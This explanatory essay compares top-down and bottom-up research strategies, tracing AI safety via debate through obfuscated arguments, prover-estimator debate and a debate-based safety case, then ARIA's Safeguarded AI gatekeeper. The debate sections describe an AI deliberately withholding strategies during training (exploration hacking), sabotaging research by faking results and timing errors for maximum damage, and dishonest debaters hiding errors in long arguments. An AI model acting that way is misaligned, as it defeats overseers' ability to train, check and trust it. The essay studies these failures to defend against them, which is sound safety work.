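# Top-down and bottom-up strategies for building safe advanced AI, and how to divide effort between them

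## The two strategies and the risk each one carries

People can build something complicated top-down or bottom-up. Someone working top-down starts from a design for the whole system, splits it into components, and then works on those components. Someone working bottom-up builds and checks components first, then looks for a whole that uses them. A component can be a program, a training method, a measuring tool, a theorem or a concept.

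AI safety researchers face this choice because nobody has a complete design for an AI system that is far more capable than people and reliably safe. They can sketch such a system and then work on the missing parts, or they can build parts that seem useful for almost any safe system and leave the sketch for later.

A top-down plan may depend on a component that nobody can build, while bottom-up research may produce a component that no eventual design needs. These failures also become clear at different times, which matters to funders. A planner learns that a component is impossible, or at least much too hard, when somebody seriously tries to build it. A bottom-up researcher may not learn that a component is unneeded until somebody else has a full design, which could take decades.

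### A word counter, built twice

*Top down design* (2015), a programmer's blog post, describes a small job in which a friend offers $200 for a command-line tool that counts words, like the Unix tool wc. The programmer promises an alpha on Saturday and a beta version on Sunday, with $100 due after the alpha. The post argues that a programmer should split a big task according to what the user needs, and that this always means working from the top.

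In the top-down version, the programmer might start by writing down the requirement (given a file, print the number of words in it) and a main program of three lines (read the file, count the words, print the number). None of those three routines exists yet, so the programmer puts in stubs, which are placeholders that return a fixed answer. The program now runs, but it prints 7 for every file. The programmer then refines "count the words" into splitting the text into words and counting the pieces, and refines "split the text" into cutting it at the spaces. This is called decomposition. Each step replaces a vague instruction with smaller, more precise ones, until the programming language has a command for every one of them.

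Suppose the friend then mentions that half his files are in Thai, which doesn't put spaces between words. "Split the text into words" was a single line in the design, but it now requires finding a dictionary and settling ambiguous cases. Testing with a stub couldn't reveal this problem, because a stub returns its answer whether or not anyone can write the real routine. The programmer had made the feasibility assumption that somebody could build this component by Sunday and to the standard the friend expects.

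The bottom-up version begins with a library. The programmer writes four routines, which read files of any size, split text at spaces, convert capitals to lowercase, and count how often each word occurs, and tests each one the day it is finished. This early testing is an advantage over the top-down version, where the routines that do the actual work come last. But a word counter needs only the reader and the splitter. The other two routines are wasted effort unless another customer wants a list of the most common words.

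A subtler problem is that parts that work separately can fail together. If the reader passes on a large file in chunks of 4,096 characters, and the splitter treats each chunk as a separate text, any word that straddles two chunks is counted twice. The tool then gives the wrong number even though both routines passed their own tests. The question of whether properties of the parts also hold for the whole is called the problem of composition.

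Toy examples make every method look better than it is. Edsger Dijkstra complained in lecture notes from the technical university in Eindhoven that he had to use small programs to teach how to write large ones, when the difference in scale was a major source of the difficulty.

### Where the terms come from

Programmers took up the top-down method around 1970. Harlan Mills of IBM tested his ideas on structured programming in a 1969 project to automate the New York Times's archive index, and its success spread the top-down approach through IBM and then the rest of the industry. *Program development by stepwise refinement* (Wirth, 1971) gave the method its other common name. *The Paradigms of Programming* (Floyd, 2005), an older lecture that the journal Resonance reprinted as a classic, treats the two names as synonyms for a method in which the programmer breaks the problem into a very small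 number of simpler subproblems.

In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, Parnas and Clements (1986) describe a process that is top-down almost throughout. Designers write the requirements, divide the system into modules, specify what each module offers to the others, record which programs depend on which, and only then write code. Parnas and Clements say that no system has ever been developed that way, and probably none will be. They add that even the small programs in textbooks are unrealistic, because their writers have polished them to show what they wish they had done.

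They give seven reasons. Four are that clients don't know exactly what they want, circumstances change halfway through, nobody can hold all the details in mind, and people make mistakes. Another is the top-down risk itself. Programmers learn many details only while implementing, and some of those details invalidate the design, so the programmers have to backtrack. The remaining two reasons involve bottom-up work entering the process. Designers arrive with a favourite idea that they want to use somewhere, and they have economic reasons to reuse software from another project even where it doesn't quite fit. So a top-down project normally starts with some components already made for another purpose.

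Parnas and Clements still recommend following the ideal order as closely as possible and writing the documents it would have produced. Looking for facts before coding reduces backtracking even when it misses some, and outsiders can more easily review a project that follows a known order. They also want the requirements document to mark where information is missing, and designers to keep dividing the work until each piece is small enough to throw away and restart if the programmer quits. An AI safety planner can easily mark the gaps, but dividing the work into disposable pieces is harder because one missing component may be a whole research field.

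### Backward and forward chaining

The same choice, with the same risks, arises in proving theorems, where the two strategies are called backward chaining and forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from the statement to be proved and works back through what would imply it until it reaches something already known. It can end at a premise that nobody can establish. Forward chaining starts from what is known and derives whatever follows, which can produce many true statements without ever reaching the theorem.

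*Software culture as proof strategies* (2020) applies the two strategies to software companies. An engineer who thinks "now that I have X, I bet it wouldn't be too hard to..." is chaining forward from the current state of the system. Leaders who start with an idea that would transform their industry are chaining backward. The weakness of their approach, according to the essay, is that nobody may know yet whether engineers can implement the idea in reasonable time and at reasonable quality.

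Searching for a proof from both ends can take much less work than searching from one. Suppose that ten inferences are open at every step, in either direction, and that the theorem is six steps from what is known. A blind forward search may have to go through a million (10⁶) lines of reasoning. Two three-step searches, one from each end, go through only two thousand (2 × 10³), provided that they meet. Research isn't a blind search, and nobody can list the ten next steps, so these numbers are no guide to running a laboratory. But the two efforts still have to meet, because a partial plan and a partial set of tools save no work if the tools don't fit the plan.

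### The exchange on LessWrong

On 18 January 2018, a user named cousin_it posted *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post clearly stated this old question from software as it applies to AI safety. It grew out of the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *From Announcement*, reported that the contest drew over 40 entries and awarded $15,000 to six winners. cousin_it had emailed feedback to many of the entrants and wrote the post to make public a point that had come up in most of those emails.

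Working on alignment, cousin_it wrote, is like building a bridge across a river. On the near bank are blocks that people understand, such as mathematics, physics and computer science. On the far bank are desire, empathy, comprehension and respect, which would be very useful for the bridge, but nobody knows how they work inside, and people can't reach them until the bridge is built. cousin_it would not bet the future on getting around this by training a network to imitate "human values" that nobody understands, because an imitation can pass many tests and still go wrong. The post's warnings include adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them, and the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

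The post credits the point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had made it a decade earlier in his essay "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* reposted the essay for discussion and summarized it as saying that you must truly understand the thing you are trying to make in order to make real progress. The one reader who replied there disagreed, saying that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that beat the alternatives. This objection has held up very well as a claim about what people can build, since today's leading AI systems are trained networks that nobody fully understands. It doesn't settle whether people can make such systems safe without understanding them, which was cousin_it's worry.

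A commenter on cousin_it's post, probably John Maxwell, drew the comparison with software. The commenter named the two risks, useless components and false assumptions about which components are possible, and concluded that people should take both approaches to a project as large as friendly AI (an older term for an advanced AI system that is good for humanity). The attribution to Maxwell rests on cousin_it's answer, which mentions a long post by the commenter that sketches a software design, and on *Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round*, which lists Maxwell's entry, *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration*.

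The commenter gives a better reason for pursuing both strategies than the fact that each has drawbacks. In the commenter's view, a rough design for the whole system helps people choose which components to make, even if nobody ever builds it. For example, OpenAI was then working on adversarial examples. Anyone who tried to work out whether solving that problem completely would let people build a friendly AI, and how, would learn how much the problem matters compared with other bottom-up work and which other problems also need solving. The commenter also thought prize contests would suit top-down work, since academic journals already publish bottom-up work.

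Much of the comment is about how to criticise an early design. A software architect starts with a vague idea of the whole and slightly less vague ideas of the parts, and moves through requirements, a specification, diagrams and pseudocode to working code. To tell this architect that a component is "not fully specified" is no help, because at that stage no component is. The commenter lists three objections that would help:

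- The finished system would not do what people need, even if every part worked.
- Nobody could make a certain component secure.
- Nobody could build a certain component, or building it looks at least as hard as the whole project.

The Thai splitter is a small example of the last, since counting the pieces is trivial once a program can split the text. The commenter doesn't regard doubts about a single component's security or difficulty as fatal. A competent architect proposed the component believing it was at least a little easier than the whole, so the doubts show a disagreement worth discussing. The commenter also argues that if friendly AI looks impossibly difficult, reducing it to components that look at most extremely difficult is progress. The progress is greater if those components could be ready before AI systems match people generally, because researchers could then try to finish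 the safety technology before the dangerous one, a policy known as differential technological development.

cousin_it was not persuaded and called software development a poor metaphor. The answer cites Ron Jeffries, a programmer who set out to write a Sudoku solver by a method called extreme programming without knowing about backtracking search, the standard technique of trying a digit, going on, and undoing it when a contradiction turns up. By cousin_it's account he blundered about for a few weeks and then stopped. Fundamental science is the better comparison, cousin_it argued, because there people come to understand things step by step. Contestants should try to push the frontier of understanding forward by an inch and leave the whole of alignment alone. By that test the commenter's software sketch had failed, since a careful reading of it had taught cousin_it nothing about alignment.

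The commenter replied that the same reasoning holds in science. In the commenter's view, thinking like a scientist lets you chain forward and thinking like an engineer lets you chain backward, and someone who never thinks like an engineer does basic research that could end up anywhere. Jeffries's failure seems to support the commenter at least as much as it supports cousin_it, because a programmer who starts by asking what would solve a Sudoku has a fair chance of noticing that an idea is missing. The rest of the exchange relied on analogies, and researchers still dispute which strategy to prefer.

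They were also using "black box" in different ways. In software design, Parnas and Clements want every module to have a black-box interface specification that describes its visible effects and, where necessary, its accuracy limits, so that other programmers can rely on the module without looking inside. "Empathy" on the far bank has no such specification. Another commenter under the post made nearly the same distinction, between boxes that people have good grounds to expect will behave and boxes whose behaviour they can hardly reason about. A top-down plan has to contain some black boxes. The warning from cousin_it applies when the planner treats a box as a component despite having only a name for it.

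### Two other distinctions that get mixed up with this one

Top-down and bottom-up strategies differ in whether researchers start with a design for the whole system and use it to choose what to work on. Either strategy can use theory or experiment. A top-down researcher might prove that a design would be safe if its components met their specifications, or might run a crude version of the whole system with people standing in for the missing parts. A bottom-up researcher might measure what goes on inside a trained network, or might prove theorems about ideal decision-makers before anyone has a system that could use them.

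The other confusion comes from machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act morally. There, "top-down" means programming a moral theory into the machine, such as a rule to maximize total happiness, and "bottom-up" means letting the machine learn its values from data or experience. These terms describe where the machine's values come from, not the order in which its makers work. A team that draws up a complete design with a component for learning human values from data is working top-down on a machine that ethicists would call bottom-up. A group could also work bottom-up on what ethicists call a top-down approach, by writing moral rules in formal logic before anyone has designed a machine to run them.

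## AI safety via debate, a plan whose central assumption failed and was revised

Four months after the exchange on LessWrong, three researchers at OpenAI published a top-down plan, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper described a complete method for training AI systems to be honest, argued that it would work if certain assumptions about people and machines held, and gave reasons why they might not. One of those assumptions did turn out to be false in the form the plan needed. Researchers revised the plan instead of dropping it, so debate shows what can happen to a top-down strategy after a feasibility assumption fails.

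Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight, which means helping people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate the systems' answers. That works for a summary of a short article, but not for ten thousand lines of code or a proof in a field the rater has never studied. Irving and colleagues wanted a second AI system to point out what the rater would miss.

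### How the game works

A developer shows a question to two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob. Each states an answer, and the answers may match. Alice and Bob then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which said the most useful true things. The debate is zero-sum. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. To save people's time, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, users need only the opening answer.

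Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge might choose Bali at first because it sounds warmer, switch to Alaska after Alice's objection, and return to Bali after Bob's answer. The systems have picked out the one line of argument that decides the question, so the judge can follow that line without learning everything about either place.

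The plan depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a lying system loses on average, and training pushes both systems towards honesty. Irving and colleagues considered this an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

### The argument from complexity theory

"AI safety via debate" bases its theoretical case on a comparison with the classes computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in the class NP, the judge can check a solution that somebody else supplies, such as a completed Sudoku, even if it couldn't find one itself. Adding an opponent who can object lets the judge settle questions of the form "is there a move that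 works whatever the reply?", and each extra round adds another layer to the questions it can settle. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

Counting primes shows how this is possible. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and if her two counts add up to 78,500, at least one of them must be false. Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half in two, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can expose Alice's false total just by checking her addition and testing whether that one number is prime.

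But Bob can point to the false half only if he knows how many primes it contains. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address how Bob would know this. The hard part stays untested, as it did with the stubs in the word counter. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and said that experiments would have to determine whether debate works with real people and real models.

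### Handwritten digits and six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six bright pixels chosen at random, and 48.2% of the time when shown four.

In the debate version, both players saw the whole image. An honest player named the true digit, a liar named a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge decided which named digit better fitted the revealed pixels. The experimenters ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the honest player only if all nine lies failed. The honest player won on 88.9% of images when six pixels were revealed and on 85.2% when four were. When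 the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

The result supported the central claim, but only in a very small setting. It tested almost nothing about training, since the players weren't trained networks. They used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge any number of times. The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player could have shown that a digit wasn't an 8 by revealing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. So even with strong players, an honest side can lose because the rules prevent it from presenting its evidence.

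### What has to be true for the plan to work

The plan needs judges who can be persuaded by good arguments. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worried that if a judge liked a false claim, no reply from Bob would change the judge's mind. They also wondered whether a judge could follow a debate about a proof thousands of pages long if Alice said the first mistake was in Lemma 23.8 and the judge didn't understand most of the words in that lemma. In theory, a judge above a certain level of skill is good enough, but nobody knew whether people reach that level.

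Debate requires debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that the weaker side can't refute. An honest debater must also be able to find the flaw in a false argument. And a model trained by debate shouldn't be much less capable than one trained without it, since developers would otherwise choose the more capable model.

Debate also requires self-play training to come close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, and behaviour near that state to be honest. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that could prevent this. Both systems learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. The first system to start lying again then beats the other.

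### The flaw that neither side can find

The assumption about finding flaws failed. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original plan, and Elizabeth Barnes ran debates, many about physics questions, in which people played all the parts. In December 2020, their *Debate update* reported that dishonest debaters had found several ways to win and that the researchers had changed the rules to stop most of these tactics.

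Some debaters were evasive, so the rules made both sides state explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Others used a word in one sense early on and in another later, so the rules added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument was disputed later. To discourage debaters from repeatedly steering back to the same question, the rules deducted a small part of their score each time they chose where the debate went next.

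One tactic survived all these changes. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that contained a serious error, with neither side knowing where it was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater cites a test proving that the number has factors. The dishonest debater picks a suitable size and claims that the number has no prime factors below that size and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which because nobody can work out where the factors lie.

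Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments worried them more. To build one, a debater starts with the answer it is defending and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the procedure many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater ends up with many plausible but false subclaims, which together can support almost any conclusion. A debater can do this without exceptional cunning, and the finished argument looks like an honest one.

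An argument might have 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and contain one error. A judge who checks one random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step, just as they would in an honest argument. If the judge began undecided between "no errors" and "one error", a correct step raises the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to about 50.03%. After 500 different steps without an error, the chance is still only 67%. Checking all 1,000 would show whether the argument is sound, but then the debate would save the judge no work.

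An argument of the same length can be much easier to check if it can tolerate some errors. Suppose its conclusion could be false only if at least 200 of its 1,000 steps were wrong. If the conclusion were false, checking ten random steps would then find an error about nine times in ten. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust arguments that were either short enough to search for errors or robust in this way, but they believed that neither kind could justify many important decisions.

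They had previously hoped for far more. In theory, debate with cross-examination could handle an even larger class of problems than PSPACE, again assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. They now thought that if debaters were limited to reasonable computing time, a judge could trust only conclusions whose full proof the debaters had the resources to check. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The experiments added evidence that ordinary people, arguing in ordinary language, could often produce situations where it was. This is a good argument for testing a top-down plan early with people in place of the machines, since no one had to wait for capable language models to discover the problem.

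The same problem affects factored cognition, the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into small questions that others answer separately. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes explained how amplification, a training method related to debate, would use it. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks, a second model learns to imitate that person working with copies of the first, and so on, until the latest model imitates a huge tree of helpers. The physics debates were partly a test of whether such splitting works, and the trees of questions grew quickly. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that each had about 30 questions with less than half of the tree filled in. At the bottom of the tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask of anyone.

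### Writing out the whole argument

One way to stop people hiding errors in an unwritten argument is to make them write it down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras worked out such a protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They wanted the honest debater to need little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements to stay fixed however long the problem is. For example, a person judging a debate about a legal contract would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. They proved that such protocols exist for several settings, including one in which human judgements are partly random, and checked the main theorem for that setting in the proof assistant Lean.

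This deals with the factoring trick, because a debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors would now have to write out a check of every candidate, which would take impossibly long. The new assumption is that an honest debater can write out its whole argument too. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this method to asking a programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works and to answer every plausible criticism. A model may correctly judge that its code is right without being able to produce such a document at a practical length. The original game was attractive mainly because it avoided this problem by exploring only one branch of the argument.

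### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate, the later revision, still follows a single branch of the argument but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits the main claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability and doesn't have to attack any of them. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward proportional to its size.

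If Alice presents the same faulty 1,000-step argument ten subclaims at a time over three rounds, Bob knows that one of the first ten must be false, but not which. Bob therefore gives each a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. These numbers are consistent, because Bob expects exactly one of the ten to be false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably choose a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. Bob's estimate is then off by about a hundredth in the second round and a thousandth in the third. Alice earns almost nothing and loses, whereas in the original game Bob lost if nobody could find the flaw.

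Bob could give the same numbers when Alice is honest. If her argument is sound but needs all ten subclaims, he can still assign 90% to each and zero to the conclusion. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so Alice could point to only a small error in any of them. The protocol can't distinguish a delicate true argument from a delicate false one, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee success for honest provers only when the argument is stable.

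Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed from the truth, in whatever combination does most harm. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes is then at most ρ times ε, so a smaller ρ means a more robust argument. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. If 40 of 60 studies are favourable, overturning ten of them removes the majority. When those ten are chosen at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 1,000 necessary steps, changing one step at random is enough to change the conclusion. Each step then has a one in 1,000 chance of being changed, so ρ is 1,000.

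With this condition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover who can split a question into stable subclaims, and can answer every one of them, wins against any estimator. They also proved that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low while using a comparable amount of computing, even when the argument isn't stable. When stability fails, the protocol rejects some true arguments along with the false ones, so it becomes less useful but shouldn't become less safe. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of true arguments it would reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for the messier, evidence-based ones.

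Stability also affects how many debates training needs. In the original game, with three rounds and ten subclaims per round, a critic who picked subclaims at random would catch a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. If each step of the argument were a simple majority vote among ten true subclaims, ρ would be 2, and a useful signal would appear after roughly 2³ = 8 debates, ignoring constant factors.

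The theorem does not yet provide a practical training method. Its bound on the size of the estimator contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, as in the example above. The proof also builds its estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but does not show whether training would find it. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

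An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops similarly efficient protocols in which a single prover faces the judge, without a second debater. If these protocols work for the questions people care about, the debate step that researchers have been repairing may be unnecessary.

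### From a plan to a list of gaps

By 2025 the plan had several known gaps and no agreed order for addressing them. In its May 2025 research agenda, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a way to set that order. The team writes a safety case sketch, a draft of the argument a developer would one day have to make that a system is safe for a stated use. Wherever the argument needs evidence that doesn't exist, the team defines a separate problem and looks for people who could solve it, including theorists who have never worked on AI safety and whom the Institute can fund.

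The team's reason for starting from the whole is close to the one the commenter gave cousin_it in 2018. The team argues that without a map of how the problems depend on each other, researchers drift towards whatever is theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect other things the system needs. It thinks people who don't know the full argument can work on most of the problems on its list separately and at the same time.

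Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, applied the method to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps twelve hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Their case for trusting the agent rests on four claims.

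The opening claim is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, so that neither side could do much better with another strategy. A developer can see that the rewards have stopped rising, but they might have stopped because the model is avoiding certain strategies on purpose, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking, and it could happen if a model knew a strong counterargument but withheld it to keep people from learning of it. One proposed test is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob, and see whether Alice's rewards fall. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap. They also say it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main concern here, and they left the box for evidence empty.

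The next claim is that a well-played game gives correct answers nearly all the time. Nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth, which was the original problem, so the sketch compares them with the results of an imaginary exhaustive debate in which people judge every branch of every argument. A developer must show that the actual game gives almost the same results as the exhaustive one, and the proof about obfuscated arguments applies to this step. The developer must also show that the exhaustive debate would be right, which requires stable arguments and judges without serious systematic errors. The evidence box for stability is also empty. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges to be among the hardest parts of the case, because training averages out random mistakes but not shared prejudices.

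The repair also reintroduced an old weakness. A prover could define a term one way in one subclaim and differently in another. Cross-examination had dealt with this kind of trick in 2020, but prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination. Somebody working only on obfuscated arguments could easily have missed this weakness, but it is visible in the sketch because the claim about correctness requires resistance to both problems at once.

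The agent must also stay honest when it meets new kinds of work after the initial training. The proposed solution is to keep training it for as long as it is in use. Its actions are still judged through debate, and the developer updates the model at regular intervals.

The last claim is that the remaining errors can't do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent saves its errors for the places where they do the most damage. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and at most one in 1,000 is bad. It can then take about ten bad actions before the next reset. The argument holds if producing a convincing false paper takes fifty bad actions, but fails if it takes five. It also fails if the agent can plan across resets. The argument applies only where a few errors are tolerable, which Buhl and colleagues say probably won't be true of the most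 dangerous systems.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't very strong with current techniques, which is what they wrote the sketch to show. The sketch also makes the top-down approach less fragile, because it describes what a debate protocol has to achieve without insisting on one protocol. Prover-estimator debate was still unpublished when the sketch appeared, and the later correction to its theorem didn't undermine the argument's structure. A reader who commented on the Institute's agenda didn't expect debate to work at all, but was glad that working through it had led to broadly useful subproblems. The person who replied agreed that some of the ideas should be independent of debate. Work on exploration hacking, for instance, would matter for other training methods too, though theorems about the estimator's size probably wouldn't.

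### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments available to Buhl and colleagues used one set of reading-comprehension questions and didn't break arguments down very far. Newer ones use a wider range of questions, and the results for human judges are fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading an exchange between two AI debaters. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after debate but fell by 1.3% after consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge. AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

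A newer experiment found a larger gain for human judges and no consistent gain for AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs, so that debate wouldn't get credit for answers they already knew. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit. Among AI judges in one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be chance. The lack of a consistent gain for AI judges matters for the plan's economics, because developers would want them to handle most of the debates.

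It is harder to say whether truth has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuade best when they defend what they believe, and presents this as support for the central claim of 2018. But a model can sincerely believe something false. The same experiment found that arguing against their beliefs could lead models to write more elaborate and higher-quality arguments, so a judge who favors polish may choose the wrong side. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines how judges respond to style. Its instructions to the debating models fix the evidence and conclusion of each turn and vary only the style in which the turn connects them. A judge whose verdict changes between two such versions is responding to presentation.

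Those experiments tested finished models, but the plan is to use debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model through debate, with another AI model as judge. The experimenters compared three formats: Alice's answer alone, the answer followed by Bob's criticism, and both followed by Alice's rebuttal. They also weakened the judge until it couldn't solve the problems unaided. With the weak judge, each added turn kept the verdicts accurate for longer during training and made the trained model more accurate. A weak judge with the rebuttal did nearly as well as a stronger judge without it. This is the effect predicted in the 2018 plan. However, the judge's verdicts still got worse as training went on, and the experimenters noted that Bob easily swayed the weak judge.

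The longest of those training debates had three turns, while obfuscated arguments and stability concern claims that debaters split repeatedly. In its agenda, the Institute asks for a set of questions to test whether AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments at all, and for trials of stability that change answers slightly and measure how often the conclusion flips. It also asks for models deliberately trained to hack their exploration, so that researchers can practise catching them. Stability is precisely defined, but until somebody runs such tests, it remains an unmeasured assumption for the kinds of question a research agent would face. The assumption about judges is harder to test, since people can measure their own errors only on questions whose answers they can find out some other way.

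## Safeguarded AI, a programme that moved from a complete workflow to general tools

Safeguarded AI began as a top-down plan in which the final verdict would come from a proof checker rather than from human judges, as in debate. A proof checker is a small program that mechanically verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, launched the programme in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. In 2025 ARIA cancelled a central part of it because the programme's director thought the missing component would soon exist whether or not ARIA paid for it.

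### The gatekeeper

Developers now test an AI model by putting a finite set of questions to it, or by asking skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour, and release it if failures are rare enough. David Dalrymple, the first director, objected in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that these tests can reveal a problem but give very little confidence that there isn't one, because users will try things that no tester thought of. He wanted a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe outcome would stay below a fixed limit for every starting condition in a stated family, which could be infinite.

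Such a guarantee needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment where the AI system will act. It also needs a safety specification, which states what must not happen and how unlikely it has to be. The third requirement is a proof certificate, an argument that the system meets the specification in that world model, written so that a simple program can check it. People deploy the system only if the program accepts the certificate. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

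In this plan, some AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, while others search for proofs. A modified training process produces the system that will act. Dalrymple wanted to keep the models that help with the world model at roughly human level, since people have to audit the result. The model that searches for proofs could be far more capable than any person, and nobody would have to trust it, because the checker rejects any faulty proof.

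He divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute a sceptical claim. The first claim was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, which the "scaffolding" area would answer by building the modelling language, the proof checker and the interfaces. The second was that a provably safe system couldn't compete economically, which the machine-learning area would answer by training one. The third was that nobody would use such a system, which the applications area would answer by getting an organization to use one. The plan's main feasibility assumptions are that these three claims are false.

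### How it would balance a power grid

Dalrymple suggested electricity grids as one of the demonstrations. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and storage and renewable power make this more complicated. A grid also meets his criteria for an early test because engineers understand the physics and can measure it, existing control systems provide a comparison, and much of the difficulty comes from the number of parts.

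Suppose a team wants an AI controller for a regional power grid. To build the world model, the team would collect network maps, engineering drawings, demand records and weather data. AI models would turn these into proposed equations, and engineers would review each change, much as programmers review code. The finished model would describe how the grid responds when a power station fails, with ranges for uncertain quantities.

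Grid operators, regulators and the people who depend on the grid would work out the specification. Some of it is ordinary engineering, such as keeping the frequency within 1% of 50 hertz. Dalrymple's own example concerns people:

P(someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would not have come to harm if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Training would use the world model and the specification to produce a neural network that reads the state of the grid and sends instructions to power stations and batteries. Whenever the proof search found a situation in which the network broke the specification, that situation would go into the training data.

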